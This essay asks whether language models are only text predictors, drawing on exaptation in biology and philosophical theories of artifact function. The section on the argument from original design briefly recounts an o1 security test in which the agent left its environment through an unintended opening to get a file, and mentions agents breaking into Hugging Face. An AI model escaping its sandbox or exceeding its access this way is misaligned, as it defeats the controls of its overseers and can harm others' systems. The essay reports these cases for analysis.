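# When text predictors become agents: exaptation, acquired function and arguments from original design

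## Text predictors, agents and the argument from original design

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers first train it only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. They then adapt it for other work, such as answering questions, writing software or operating a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all made this way. A familiar argument holds that because these systems were built to predict text, they are text predictors, and fears about machines that pursue goals are mistaken.

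The argument depends on how a thing's original purpose bears on what it is now. Biologists and philosophers debated this question about feathers, bones and tools long before language models existed.

### How a base model learns to predict

The model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Developers take an existing passage, cut it off at an arbitrary point, feed the first part to the model and compare its prediction with the token that follows. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a 2025 podcast episode, gives the example of "two plus three equals", after which the token to predict is "five".

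The guess takes the form of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a text of T tokens, the training objective is to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the penalty for one token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives "five" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 (with natural logarithms). If it gives 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. As *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) sets out, a language model of this kind breaks the probability of a whole text into a product of next-token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model with the lowest loss is the one that gives the whole real text the highest probability.

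After each round of guesses, the backpropagation algorithm works out how much each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, contributed to the loss. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 175 billion weights. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the loss depends in an almost law-like way on the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power used in training, which helps explain why companies have spent billions training models to predict the next token. Generating text uses the same model but leaves its weights unchanged. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

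A model that has had only this training is a base model. Its loss measures fit to existing text, so nothing in its objective refers to truth or to helping anybody. The journalist Kelsey Piper gives an example in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Given the words "who was the president in 1880", the base version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, continued the sentence with an invented detail about "the first president ever to resign under fire" instead of naming a president. GPT-2 is a weak predictor, as Piper admits, but a stronger one could also continue the sentence, since a fragment like that in a history book is usually followed by more prose about the person.

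Base models have uses beyond continuing documents. Anyone can phrase a task as a text whose natural continuation is the answer, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as prompting. If the prompt includes a few worked examples, the model will often handle a new case the same way. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) remarks that this is odd. Nobody trained the model to learn from examples, so there is "seemingly a mismatch" between its training and the job users give it.

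### Post-training, scaffolds and agents

Most people use products built on models that have had further training, called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides post-training into several techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a dataset chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those that people do not. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does the same for right and wrong answers in tasks such as mathematics and programming. All of these techniques change the weights, but reinforcement learning also changes the objective. The model still produces one token at a time, but it is now trained to increase the reward its own responses receive, rather than to predict the next token in an existing document.

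A language model only emits text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as stateless, meaning that it computes an output from an input and keeps nothing between calls. Other software, called the scaffold or harness, has to store what has happened and carry out whatever the text calls for. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, defines the scaffold as every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. This includes the standing instructions at the start of each call, the code that reads and carries out the model's tool requests, and the code that extracts a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts the tools themselves, such as a web browser or a memory.

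The model and scaffold work in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a record of the situation so far, and the model returns text that may contain a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the outcome to the record and calls the model again. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can do post-training on their own, the scaffold also handles permissions and compresses the record.

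An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to pursue a goal and adjusts them in response to what happens. In current practice, an agent consists of a model and a scaffold, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* stresses that its behaviour depends on both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to.

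### What "original purpose" can mean

People who appeal to the original purpose of a language model may have any of four things in mind.

The narrowest is the training objective. For a base model, this is the loss given above, and people have little reason to dispute it because anyone with the training code can see what it is.

The builders' intention, or design intent, is a different matter, because an engineer can minimise next-token loss without caring about next tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, aims to instil "a broad base of information and contextual understanding". The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), places the companies' aim, which is profit, one level above the prediction exercise. He compares the companies' role in producing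 AI to evolution's role in producing human beings. On his account, they adopted prediction to get a machine to learn, because writing everything in by hand would have been inefficient.

A system's marketed use is what its seller offers it for, and one model can have several. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 under language systems and Claude Code under AI agents, although Claude Code is a scaffold for running Claude models.

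The last candidate is the effect for which training kept certain weights. If a model contains a circuit that adds small numbers, training probably kept it because adding reduced the loss on passages like "two plus three equals". Alexander gives a stranger example from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents features such as the number of characters in the line so far as positions along helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by a kind of rotation. Counting characters is not part of the training objective, but it is what those weights contributed.

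It is debatable whether such effects are functions in the philosophical sense. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says that it is arguably difficult to find a function in pre-training that concerns the world beyond the text. It reports that the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière seem sympathetic to that doubt, though they suggest that some prompts set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next token correctly.

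### Adaptation, exaptation and the feather

Evolutionary biology had similar trouble with the word "adaptation". Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists used it both for features that natural selection built for their present role and for features that are useful now, however they arose. They borrowed an example from Darwin. Young mammals have unfused skull bones, which help them through birth and may even be indispensable for it. But young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have unfused skulls too, so selection for birth did not produce this feature.

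Gould and Vrba proposed to call any feature that contributes to fitness an aptation, and to sort aptations by their history.

| How the feature came about | Name of the feature | Name of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped it for its current use | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection shaped it for one use, and it later took on another | Exaptation | Effect |
| It arose without direct selection, for instance as a by-product, and later became useful | Exaptation | Effect |

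Their best-known example is the feather. They borrowed the scenario from other researchers only to try out their terms, without vouching for it. In it, feathers begin as an adaptation for insulation. Feathers on the arms then prove useful for catching insects, which makes them an exaptation for that use. Selection enlarges them and arranges them along the arm, because a bigger surface catches more insects. These changes are secondary adaptations, which fit an existing feature to its new use. The large arm feathers then prove useful for flight, which makes them an exaptation again, and selection then reworks the feathers, the skeleton and the control of the muscles for flying.

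In the last step of the sequence, the black heron of Africa fishes by holding its wings forward over shallow water like an umbrella, so that their shade helps it see its prey. Its wings seem no different from those of close relatives that do not hunt this way. The wing is therefore an exaptation for shading, while the inherited behaviour of holding it there is an adaptation for fishing. A part can take on a new use without changing, provided that something around it changes.

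Gould and Vrba used these terms strictly. "Adaptations have functions; exaptations have effects", they wrote. When feathers first helped an animal into the air, flight was an effect of the feathers, not their function. Likewise, calling a language model's capability an exaptation does not give it a new function. If anything, it implies that the capability lacks one, since the word means that selection did not build the feature for that role. Only the secondary adaptations have functions in that role. Later writers have used the term more loosely. *Consciousness at sea*, a 2025 paper, describes exaptations as features that do serve an adaptive function, but not the one for which selection first favoured them.

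Applying these terms to software requires a counterpart to natural selection. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, propose reinforcement learning. It makes the model produce successful responses more often, much as a successful type of organism becomes more common in its population. The comparison is looser for next-token training, in which no variants compete and the algorithm computes which way to adjust each weight. Like natural selection, though, both kinds of training retain what had a certain effect, and that is probably enough for the terms to apply.

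A harder objection comes from biology. Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation* (2013), complained that the term has no formal definition to separate it from adaptation. Most traits are under several selective pressures at once, and the balance among them shifts over time and from place to place, often with no clear point at which a trait became exapted. Nearly every trait also descends from an earlier version with a different use, so every adaptation could count as an exaptation, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. They also counted articles in evolutionary biology and found that use of the term, relative to "adaptation" and its cognates, had declined since 1997. The year before, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* had reported that the concept was now part of textbook biology. Both could be true, but the term's popularity matters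 less than the missing boundary, which is also a problem for language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the stages of development often overlap and repeat, and developers continue fine-tuning after release. It may therefore be just as hard to say when a text predictor became something else.

Larson and colleagues wanted to keep the word "exaptation" because it had been used successfully in the history of technology, where people usually choose a new use on purpose. Engineers built the magnetron for radar and later used it to heat food. Carnival performers in Trinidad made steel drums out of 55-gallon oil containers. Larson and colleagues proposed to reserve "exaptation" for cases like these, in which somebody deliberately and unambiguously reassigns a function, and to call the products of blind selection adaptations. Under their proposal, an exaptation has a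 new function by definition, which reverses the older usage on this point. A company that sets out to turn a base model into a coding agent has exapted it in this sense and given it a new function. For Gould and Vrba, the same step produces only an effect until further training fits the model to the job.

### The argument in steps

Someone making the argument from original design infers what a system is from what its makers built it to do, then uses that conclusion to infer what people need to fear from it.

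1. The model's makers built it to predict text.
2. What makers build an artifact for fixes what it is.
3. So the model is a text predictor and not an agent.
4. So warnings about agents do not apply to it.

Step 2 is a form of function essentialism, the view that an artifact's function fixes what kind of thing it is.

Few people state the argument this plainly, and its strongest wording tends to come from critics. In support of step 1, Grzankowski and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who says that, as "an engineering fact", next-token prediction is what a language model does. Shanahan is hardly dismissing the models, since he adds that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen. Grzankowski and colleagues make the link to step 4 themselves, writing that if everyone were convinced that AI systems are just next-token predictors, it would be hard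 to see why the systems might pose an existential threat. Piper, replying to an article by Tyler Austin Harper in The Atlantic, likewise writes that the claim, if true, would be grounds to dismiss warnings about AIs acting independently against human interests.

Newport comes closest to making the argument seriously, against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had cited a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the agent had to break into a server and obtain a file, but the testers had failed to start the server. The agent found another opening that the testers had left by mistake, got out of its own environment and started the server with a command that copied the file directly to the agent. Newport thinks this was probably not an escape. On Newport's account, many web pages explain what to do when a server is down, a "word guesser" would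 continue the text along the same lines, and a control program, which is ordinary code written by people, ran the commands. Newport concludes that "there are no intentions" and "no plans".

Newport stops short of step 4, however. The episode uses the word "agent" for the control program and language model together, and argues that because agents are unpredictable, people should be careful about which tools they give them. It compares an agent to a golden retriever with a weed whacker strapped to its back. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport called the experiments behind the attack reckless and expected more such harm, though "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The warnings that Newport rejects are about machines too capable for anyone to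 control, and machines with aims of their own. Steps 3 and 4 therefore depend heavily on what "agent" means. A system can choose actions towards a goal that a user typed in, and adjust them as it goes, whether or not anyone would credit it with intentions.

Defenders of the argument say that step 1 still holds after post-training. One reader who commented on Piper's article argued that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, but the output is still a next token and almost all the information in the system comes from the base model. On this reading, step 1 covers ChatGPT as much as GPT-2.

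Step 3 follows only if steps 1 and 2 use "built for" in the same one of the four senses, and only if nothing can be both a text predictor and an agent. Step 4 follows only if the warnings depend on what kind of thing a system is, rather than on what it does when someone connects it to tools. Grzankowski and colleagues dispute step 2, arguing that functions can change.

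## What theories of function say about acquired uses

The argument from original design assumes that an artifact's original purpose determines what it is. Whether this is true depends partly on whether an artifact can acquire a function its makers never gave it. Philosophers disagree about that because they disagree about what gives a thing a function.

They agree more about what a theory of function has to explain. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* collects the usual requirements. A function is more than an effect. A laptop fan makes noise, but its function is to cool the computer. A function also sets a standard, so a fan that no longer cools anything is malfunctioning. The fan's function also helps explain why it exists and has the shape it has. A theory of function for artifacts, the things people make, has to meet two more requirements. It must account for new artifacts,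 since the first zip had the function of joining two pieces of cloth although no earlier zip had done so. It must also account for what Beth Preston, a philosopher of artifacts, calls phantom functions, which some artifacts have but cannot perform. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for protecting people from the evil eye, even though there is no evil eye.

A flat-bladed screwdriver is a convenient test case. First, someone uses it once to lever the lid off a paint tin. Later, this becomes the custom among painters everywhere. Finally, a manufacturer sells screwdrivers with a tip shaped for lifting lids. The original screwdriver could always open tins, so we cannot tell from its abilities when, if ever, opening tins became one of its functions.

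### What makers and users intend

The simplest theory of function is intentionalist. As Artiga states it, an item has the function of producing an effect if and only if an agent designs, produces or uses it with the intention of achieving that effect. The screwdriver's function then depends on whose intentions count.

If users' intentions can determine function, a single object can acquire a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* attributes a view of this kind to Karen Neander and illustrates it with a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe. Because she believes the heel can deliver a hard blow and intends to use it for that, it has that function immediately, even if no earlier heel ever drove a nail.

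On one view, only the makers' intentions determine an artifact's function. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, describes this as the common-sense view and quotes Valerie Hardcastle, who thinks anyone who wants to know the function of a microwave oven need only ask the engineers. If so, the manufacturer's new model, designed to open tins, has that function, but the old screwdrivers in painters' vans never acquire it, however many tins the painters open with them.

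Both versions deal easily with prototypes and amulets, since people can intend something that has never happened or never will. They have more difficulty with functions that nobody intended, which the sociologist Robert Merton called latent functions. For example, a totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity, and an anthropologist may call that one of its functions even though no member of the group had it in mind. Makers also guess wrong about what people will want. Edison expected people to use the phonograph of 1877 for dictation, talking books and recording the last words of the dying, and treated music almost as an afterthought.

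An intentionalist can account for the phonograph's musical function by counting the intentions of its users, who certainly meant to play music on it. But this lets objects acquire functions very easily. Artiga imagines somebody who sits in a living room and decides that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest. The proposed remedy is to count only the intentions of agents who have some control over the object. That rules out the person in the living room, but not the person who opens a paint tin with a screwdriver, since that person does control the screwdriver.

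Eaton objects to the whole approach, arguing that transferring a maker's goals to a lifeless object would take "magic or something like it." This objection is probably too hasty. Money, an example from John Searle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, has its function because people collectively accept it as money, and their acceptance does not have to be transferred into the paper. A maker's intention could likewise give an object its function without altering the object. A maker-based intentionalist still needs a reason to rank the maker's intention above everyone else's.

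### A history of selection

Biology suggests a different source of functions. Hearts are for pumping blood because ancestral hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to survive and reproduce. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a general theory along these lines, which covers organs, customs, words and tools alike. Its central notion is the proper function, in the old sense of "proper" that means a thing's own. Roughly, an item has a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

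1. It is a copy of earlier items that performed the function, and it exists partly because they did.
2. It is the product of something that already has the job of achieving that effect, and that normally does so by producing items like this one.

Functions that arise in the second way are derived. They make the definition recursive, because the producer's job is itself a proper function. Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, gives the example of a chameleon that turns a shade no chameleon has turned before. Although the shade has no ancestors, the mechanism that produced it does, and its job is to hide the animal by matching its skin to the background. The new shade therefore has the derived function of hiding the chameleon. Human intentions work the same way on this theory. A device that somebody makes to open cans has that function even if it never opens one.

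Using a screwdriver once to lever the lid off a tin does not make opening tins a proper function of the tool. The user's intention only moved a hand and did not produce the screwdriver, and no manufacturer had copied earlier screwdrivers because they opened tins. Repeating the use does not change this by itself. Eaton, who defends a similar theory without appealing to makers' intentions, argues that a fork is still for carrying food to the mouth even if its owner only ever uses it to scrape burnt food off pans. Eaton also cites a survey which found that people use only one paper clip in ten to hold papers together, although that is the function of all ten.

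A customary use can become a proper function once it affects production. Suppose manufacturers keep making flat-bladed screwdrivers partly because painters buy them to open tins. Opening tins then helps explain why new screwdrivers exist, so it becomes a proper function even though the blade hasn't changed. In Eaton's biological example, breeders originally gave the Basset Hound long ears for hunting, because they trap and hold scent. Americans have not hunted with these dogs for a very long time, but breeders still select for the ears because people find them cute. Eaton calls the ears "exapted", a term from Gould and Vrba, but unlike them counts the new role as a function, since selection now maintains the ears for it.

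The first screwdriver with the new tip has a derived function, opening tins, which comes from its designer's intention. Later copies also have this function directly if the manufacturer makes them because the earlier ones opened tins.

Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only recent selection, so that things can lose functions as well as gain them. If every buyer of flat-bladed screwdrivers for the past fifty years had wanted them for opening tins and not for driving screws, driving screws would no longer be their function. Millikan had suggested something similar, but she concedes Peter Schwartz's point that a trait can also persist for reasons other than selection.

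Justin Garson widened the theory to include differential retention. An item can then gain a function by outlasting its rivals because of what it does, even if it is never copied. Garson's model is the brain, which keeps some connections between nerve cells and eliminates others. The idea extends to a painter who tries out a drawer of screwdrivers on the lid of a paint tin, throws away those that slip and keeps those that lift it. The remaining screwdrivers would have the function of opening tins, even though nobody had made a new one.

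All of these theories have trouble with things that have no record of success. A prototype has no ancestors, and if it does not work, it has no successes of its own either. Derived functions solve the problem by appealing again to the designer's intention. Without them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, one has to accept that a failed prototype has no function. That may be tolerable for a gadget that nobody copied, but it is much harder to accept for amulets, or for the beaked masks that doctors wore against the plague in the seventeenth century, an example of Preston's that Juvshik repeats in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*. The masks gave no protection, yet people went on making them well into the nineteenth century. A selectionist could say that people did so because the masks were reassuring, but that would make reassurance their function instead of protection.

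Millikan accepts that if molecules happened to collide and form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood without having the function of pumping blood, because it would have the wrong history. She compares such cases to fool's gold, which has the marks by which people recognise gold but is not gold. On her account, what a thing can do now is evidence of its function but does not constitute it. That evidence is reliable in the real world because nothing so complex has ever come about without the right sort of history.

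### What a part contributes to a system

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) denied that functions explain why natural things are there. He argued that circulation cannot explain why animals have hearts, since an artificial pump would also circulate the blood, and what a heart does is not among the causes of its existence. Millikan replied that what hearts did in earlier generations is among those causes. The hearts of an animal's ancestors kept them alive to reproduce, which is one of the reasons the animal and its heart exist.

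This dispute does not undermine Cummins's own proposal, which addresses a different question, how a system works. On the causal-role theory, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that contains it. As Millikan points out, the analyst must choose which capacity to explain, which inputs to allow and which surroundings to assume. A washing machine cleans clothes, for example, but it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. An analyst who chooses to explain the cleaning must still specify that the inputs are dirty clothes, but not clothes soaked in wet tar, and that the machine stands on a level floor.

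When somebody first opens a paint tin with a screwdriver, the obvious system consists of the person, the screwdriver and the tin. This system has the capacity to open the tin, and the screwdriver contributes the leverage. So the screwdriver functions as a tin opener from the first lid onwards, without any custom or redesign. In everyday talk about tools, Cummins also accepts use as enough to establish a function, provided it is regular. If someone regularly sharpens knives on a certain stone, sharpening knives is its function. Cummins also imagines a fragment of a ruined building that fell on a mosaic and stuck there, and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, although nobody put it there for that purpose.

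The standard objection to the causal-role theory is that it cannot account for malfunction. Millikan describes a defective can opener that cannot open a can. It has no causal role in opening cans, yet opening cans is still what it is for. The theory also counts side effects as functions. In a case Eaton borrows from Larry Wright, a small nut comes loose in an engine, falls under a valve-adjustment screw and happens to correct a badly adjusted valve. The nut now helps the engine run, but adjusting valves is not its function.

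Cummins has a partial answer to the problem of side effects. A functional analysis is more interesting when the parts have much simpler capacities than the whole, when those capacities differ in type from the one to be explained, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. By that measure many causal roles are not worth mentioning, though they are still causal roles. There is no similar answer for malfunction, and Millikan thinks none is needed. "The function of" a thing is its purpose, while a thing can "function as" something without having that purpose, as a rock functions as a paperweight. Both notions are legitimate, and saying that a screwdriver functions as a tin opener does not contradict saying that opening tins is not its function. Millikan reads Gould and Vrba's exaptations in the same way, as traits with a causal role in the animal's life that is not also a proper function.

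### Combined theories

Preston is a pluralist who accepts both notions of function for artifacts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Preston takes only direct proper functions from Millikan and adds "system functions" on Cummins's model. The proper function of a plate is to hold food. A plate under a flowerpot has the system function of a saucer, and a stack of plates on a block of tofu has the system function of a weight. On this account, a screwdriver has a system function as soon as somebody opens a tin with it, and gains a proper function when tin-opening starts to explain why people make screwdrivers. Intentions play a part, but Preston does not treat them as the starting point. People form the intention to make plates because they live in a culture that already makes them.

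Artiga complains that pluralism multiplies functions, since a hammer now has both a proper function and a system function, and both are driving nails. The complaint seems minor, because the two functions can differ, as they do when somebody first opens a tin with a screwdriver, and it is useful to have a word for each. Phantom functions are a more serious problem. Intuitively, an amulet's function is to ward something off, but it has neither a record of success nor a causal role in doing so. Preston grants that the intuition is strong but gives it up, believing that no theory can satisfy every requirement.

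Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what people do with things. Their basic notion is the use plan, a series of actions that somebody takes to reach a goal and that involves handling objects. Making coffee by filling the pot with water and the filter with grounds is a use plan for the pot, the filter and the grounds. Their ICE theory, named for intention, causal role and evolution, lays down when a person is justified in ascribing a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan:

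- **Intention:** the person believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
- **Causal role:** the person can justify these beliefs.
- **Evolution:** the person has communicated the plan and the beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds those beliefs.

Someone who improvises with a screwdriver and sees that the blade is stiff enough to lift the lid meets the first two conditions, but not the third until they tell somebody else. Once painters teach the trick to one another, they can justifiably ascribe the function to the screwdriver, although its manufacturer hasn't changed it. Houkes and Vermaas would still hesitate to call it a tin opener. They remark that a screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, although people occasionally use it as one. For them, proper use follows a plan that society has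 institutionalised, typically because recognised designers produced the plan. The new tip removes the doubt. Aspirin shows that a new plan can change an object's function without changing the object. The same tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day.

The demand for justification makes phantom functions hard to account for. Artiga cites Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy that contains one part of duck offal to 10<sup>400</sup> parts of water. Scientists who say that it cannot treat any disease still presuppose that it is for treating disease. Houkes and Vermaas can reply that their theory concerns justified ascription, and that the buyers of such remedies ascribe a function without justification. That reply meets the objection as stated, but it leaves open what the remedy's function actually is.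 The theory also cannot count the totem pole's effect on group identity as a function, since nobody has a plan for using the pole that way.

Artiga's own dual-aspect theory joins intention to reproduction in a single definition. An effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if and only if:

1. the artifact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because its members had that effect, and
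2. some agent with control over the artifact designs, produces or intends to use it for that effect.

Meeting either clause is probably enough for a marginal function, just as a penguin is a bird though not a typical one. Amulets meet only the intention clause, totem poles meet only the reproduction clause, and hammers meet both. Using the screwdriver once to open a tin gives it a marginal function of opening tins, which becomes a paradigm function if sales to painters begin to sustain the screwdriver's production. If the first screwdriver with the new tip counts as a new type, it has only a marginal function until people copy it.

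Critics worry that if functions are this easy to acquire, and an artifact's function determines what kind of thing it is, a coin would become a screwdriver as soon as someone meant to turn a screw with it. Artiga replies that function alone does not determine an artifact's kind, and that even if it did, the coin's paradigm function as money would outweigh its marginal function as a screwdriver. A theory in which functions come in degrees gives less definite answers than its rivals, but it explains why people are unsure about the function of a tool that everyone uses for something other than its intended purpose.

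### The screwdriver under each theory

The table gives the answer to whether opening tins is a function of the screwdriver.

| Theory | Used once on a tin | Used on tins by custom | Made with a tip for tins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionalist, counting users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentionalist, counting makers only | No | No | Yes, for the new model |
| Selected effects (Millikan) | No | Only if the custom helps to explain continued production | Yes; the first one has it from the designer's intention |
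| Recent selection (Godfrey-Smith) | No | Only if it helps to explain recent production | Yes, until selection for it lapses |
| Differential retention (Garson) | No | Yes, if people keep the tool over rivals because it opens tins | Yes, once people keep or copy it for that |
| Causal role (Cummins) | Yes, in the system of person, tool and tin | Yes | Yes, if it can open tins |
| Pluralism (Preston) | System function only | System function; also a proper one if production responds | Both, once makers copy it because it works |
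| ICE (Houkes and Vermaas) | Only if the user has good reasons and shares the plan | Yes, though perhaps not proper use | Yes, and proper use |
| Dual-aspect (Artiga) | Marginal function | Marginal; paradigm if production responds | Paradigm, once makers copy it because it works |

Most of the conditions in the middle column concern whether painters' habits influence the tools that people make or keep. Two people who hold the same theory can disagree about a tool because they disagree about its history.

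### Function essentialism and its critics

None of these theories says by itself what kind of thing the screwdriver is. For that, the argument from original design needs function essentialism, which Juvshik breaks down into two conditions. The artifact condition is that, necessarily, every artifact has some function. The kind condition is that, necessarily, for every kind of artifact there is a function that all members of the kind have and nothing else has:

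$$\Box\,\forall K\,\exists F\,\forall x\,(x \text{ is a } K \leftrightarrow x \text{ has } F)$$

Here K ranges over kinds of artifact, F over functions, and the box means "necessarily". If chairs are a kind, something is a chair exactly when it has the function that defines chairs, such as seating one person.

Neither condition specifies who gives a thing its function, or when. The claim that original purpose fixes what a thing is therefore needs a further premise, that the intentions of designers and producers determine an artifact's function. Juvshik finds this premise in Lynne Baker's work. Without it, function essentialism can imply that a new use changes what a thing is. For example, anyone who combined the kind condition with a user-based theory of function would have to conclude that the screwdriver became a tin opener when someone first used it to open a tin.

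Houkes and Vermaas deny that functions are basic enough to be essences. They think any account of functions that captures familiar features of use and design, such as the difference between proper and improvised use, has to define functions in terms of use plans, which makes plans more fundamental than functions. They concede that the argument would fail if somebody produced an equally good theory in which functions were primitive. An essentialist could also answer that an essence need not be primitive. For example, water is essentially H<sub>2</sub>O, although chemists define H<sub>2</sub>O in terms of hydrogen and oxygen.

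Houkes and Vermaas's argument from change is more damaging. If an artifact's original production settled its kind permanently and for everyone, aspirin could not have become a blood thinner, and plate armour could not have acquired the later uses that replaced its traditional one. They therefore hold that intentional production makes a thing an artifact, while use plans determine which kind of artifact it is. In their final definition, somebody must have produced the object for a purpose, but that purpose need not match the function that fixes its kind. They expect some redesigned or reused artifacts to change kind, and others to count as hybrids.

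Juvshik attacks both conditions with counterexamples. The counterexamples to the artifact condition are artifacts with no function, such as a doodle drawn in a boring meeting, a triangle cut out of cardboard for no further purpose, or a child's pyramid of stuffed animals. Randall Dipert's work suggests the reply that an artifact's function is the maker's reason for making it. But if someone builds a chair to calm down after a quarrel, the chair is still for sitting on, not for calming people down.

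Juvshik argues that the kind condition fails in both directions. Chairs and stools are different kinds, but both are for seating one person. Philosophers such as Crawford Elder avoid this problem by recognising only very narrow kinds, such as the Eames 1957 desk chair, but they give up the ordinary kinds that made the view attractive. Conversely, members of one kind can differ in function. Paul Bloom describes a boat whose builder intends it never to go in the water. Simon Evnine replies that this boat still has the usual function of boats, along with a conflicting one of its own. Juvshik answers that the builder could fairly protest if somebody launched it.

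That exchange rests on conflicting intuitions, but experiments on how people sort objects offer some independent support for Juvshik. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people decline to call an object a chair if it looks strange enough, even if someone made it for sitting on, but do call a plant stand a chair if it looks like one. How people classify things is not necessarily what the things are, but the results are still relevant because function essentialism drew much of its appeal from ordinary classification.

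Juvshik prefers an account on which what an artifact is depends on its makers rather than its users. On this account, an artifact is the successful product of an intention to make something of its kind, and the intended features include shape, material and appearance as well as function. A defender of original design could fall back on this account and say that the makers' whole plan determines what a thing is. The original purpose would then be only one part of the plan, and in some cases not the most important part.

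### Who can give a thing a new function

Use alone can give an object a function if functions depend on users' intentions or are causal roles. It is enough for marginal functions in Artiga's sense and system functions in Preston's. ICE theory also requires a plan for using the object that people share and have reason to trust, but it doesn't require anyone to change the object or produce new ones.

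Selected-effect theories and Preston's account of proper functions require the new use to influence what people continue to make or, in Garson's version, what they keep. They do not require redesign, as the Basset Hound's ears show. Redesign is still good evidence of that influence, because manufacturers rarely retool for a use that nobody will pay for.

The designer's intention determines an object's function only in the maker-based version of intentionalism, though Millikan also relies on it for the first item of a new type. Even there, the relevant intention is that of whoever designed the object in question. The new screwdriver's function therefore depends on what the company that reshaped the tip intended, not on what the inventor of the original screwdriver intended.

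## Play-Doh, WD-40 and the claim that language models only predict text

Grzankowski and colleagues use Play-Doh and WD-40 to discuss language models. They take a thing's function to be what its makers design it to do. But makers can keep designing a product long after the first version goes on sale, so its function can change.

Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. After children began playing with it, the manufacturer started selling it as a toy and adapted it for play by adding colours and moulds. Grzankowski and colleagues say that it became a toy, not just a wallpaper cleaner used as one. If the manufacturer had kept selling and refining it only as a wallpaper cleaner, it would have remained one, however many children played with it.

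WD-40 is their contrasting case. Its makers designed it to drive water off machine parts, but many people now use it to lubricate things and remove rust. Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the main product to make it better at either job. They conclude that it is "just a water displacer", even though it lubricates well.

They apply this test to language models twice. They first answer an imagined critic, who says that a model only does linear algebra and doesn't even predict text, by arguing that training adjusts the arithmetic until it yields good predictions, which makes the model a predictor too. They then apply the test to the claim that the model is only a predictor. Developers go on to train the model to answer questions, give advice or write medical reports. If optimising the arithmetic for prediction made it a predictor, then optimising the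 predictor for answering questions should make it something more. This is a strong argument, because anyone who calls the model a predictor on the basis of its training has already accepted the principle behind it.

A critic could reply that post-training is too small a change to matter. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* raises this objection to a related proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière, who suggest that fine-tuning for true answers could give a model a function that concerns the world and not only words. The paper argues that it would be odd for a fairly marginal procedure to make the difference when pre-training is responsible for most of what makes the models impressive. That may be a good point about where meaning comes from, but it is a weaker one about function. Dye and a set of moulds are also small changes to a lump of dough, but on Grzankowski and colleagues'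 account, function depends on what the later changes were for.

### Is WD-40 a lubricant?

The company rejects their verdict and lists the claim that WD-40 is "not really a lubricant" on its page of myths about the product. It describes WD-40 as a blend of lubricants, with other ingredients that displace water, prevent corrosion, penetrate and remove dirt. Elsewhere it calls WD-40 a light lubricant and recommends it for the pivot points of bicycles. A company has an interest in describing its product broadly, so these statements are poor evidence of what the inventor had in mind, but they are better evidence of what the company makes WD-40 for now. Someone who thinks that only makers' intentions count would still have to explain why the first maker's intention should outrank the present maker's.

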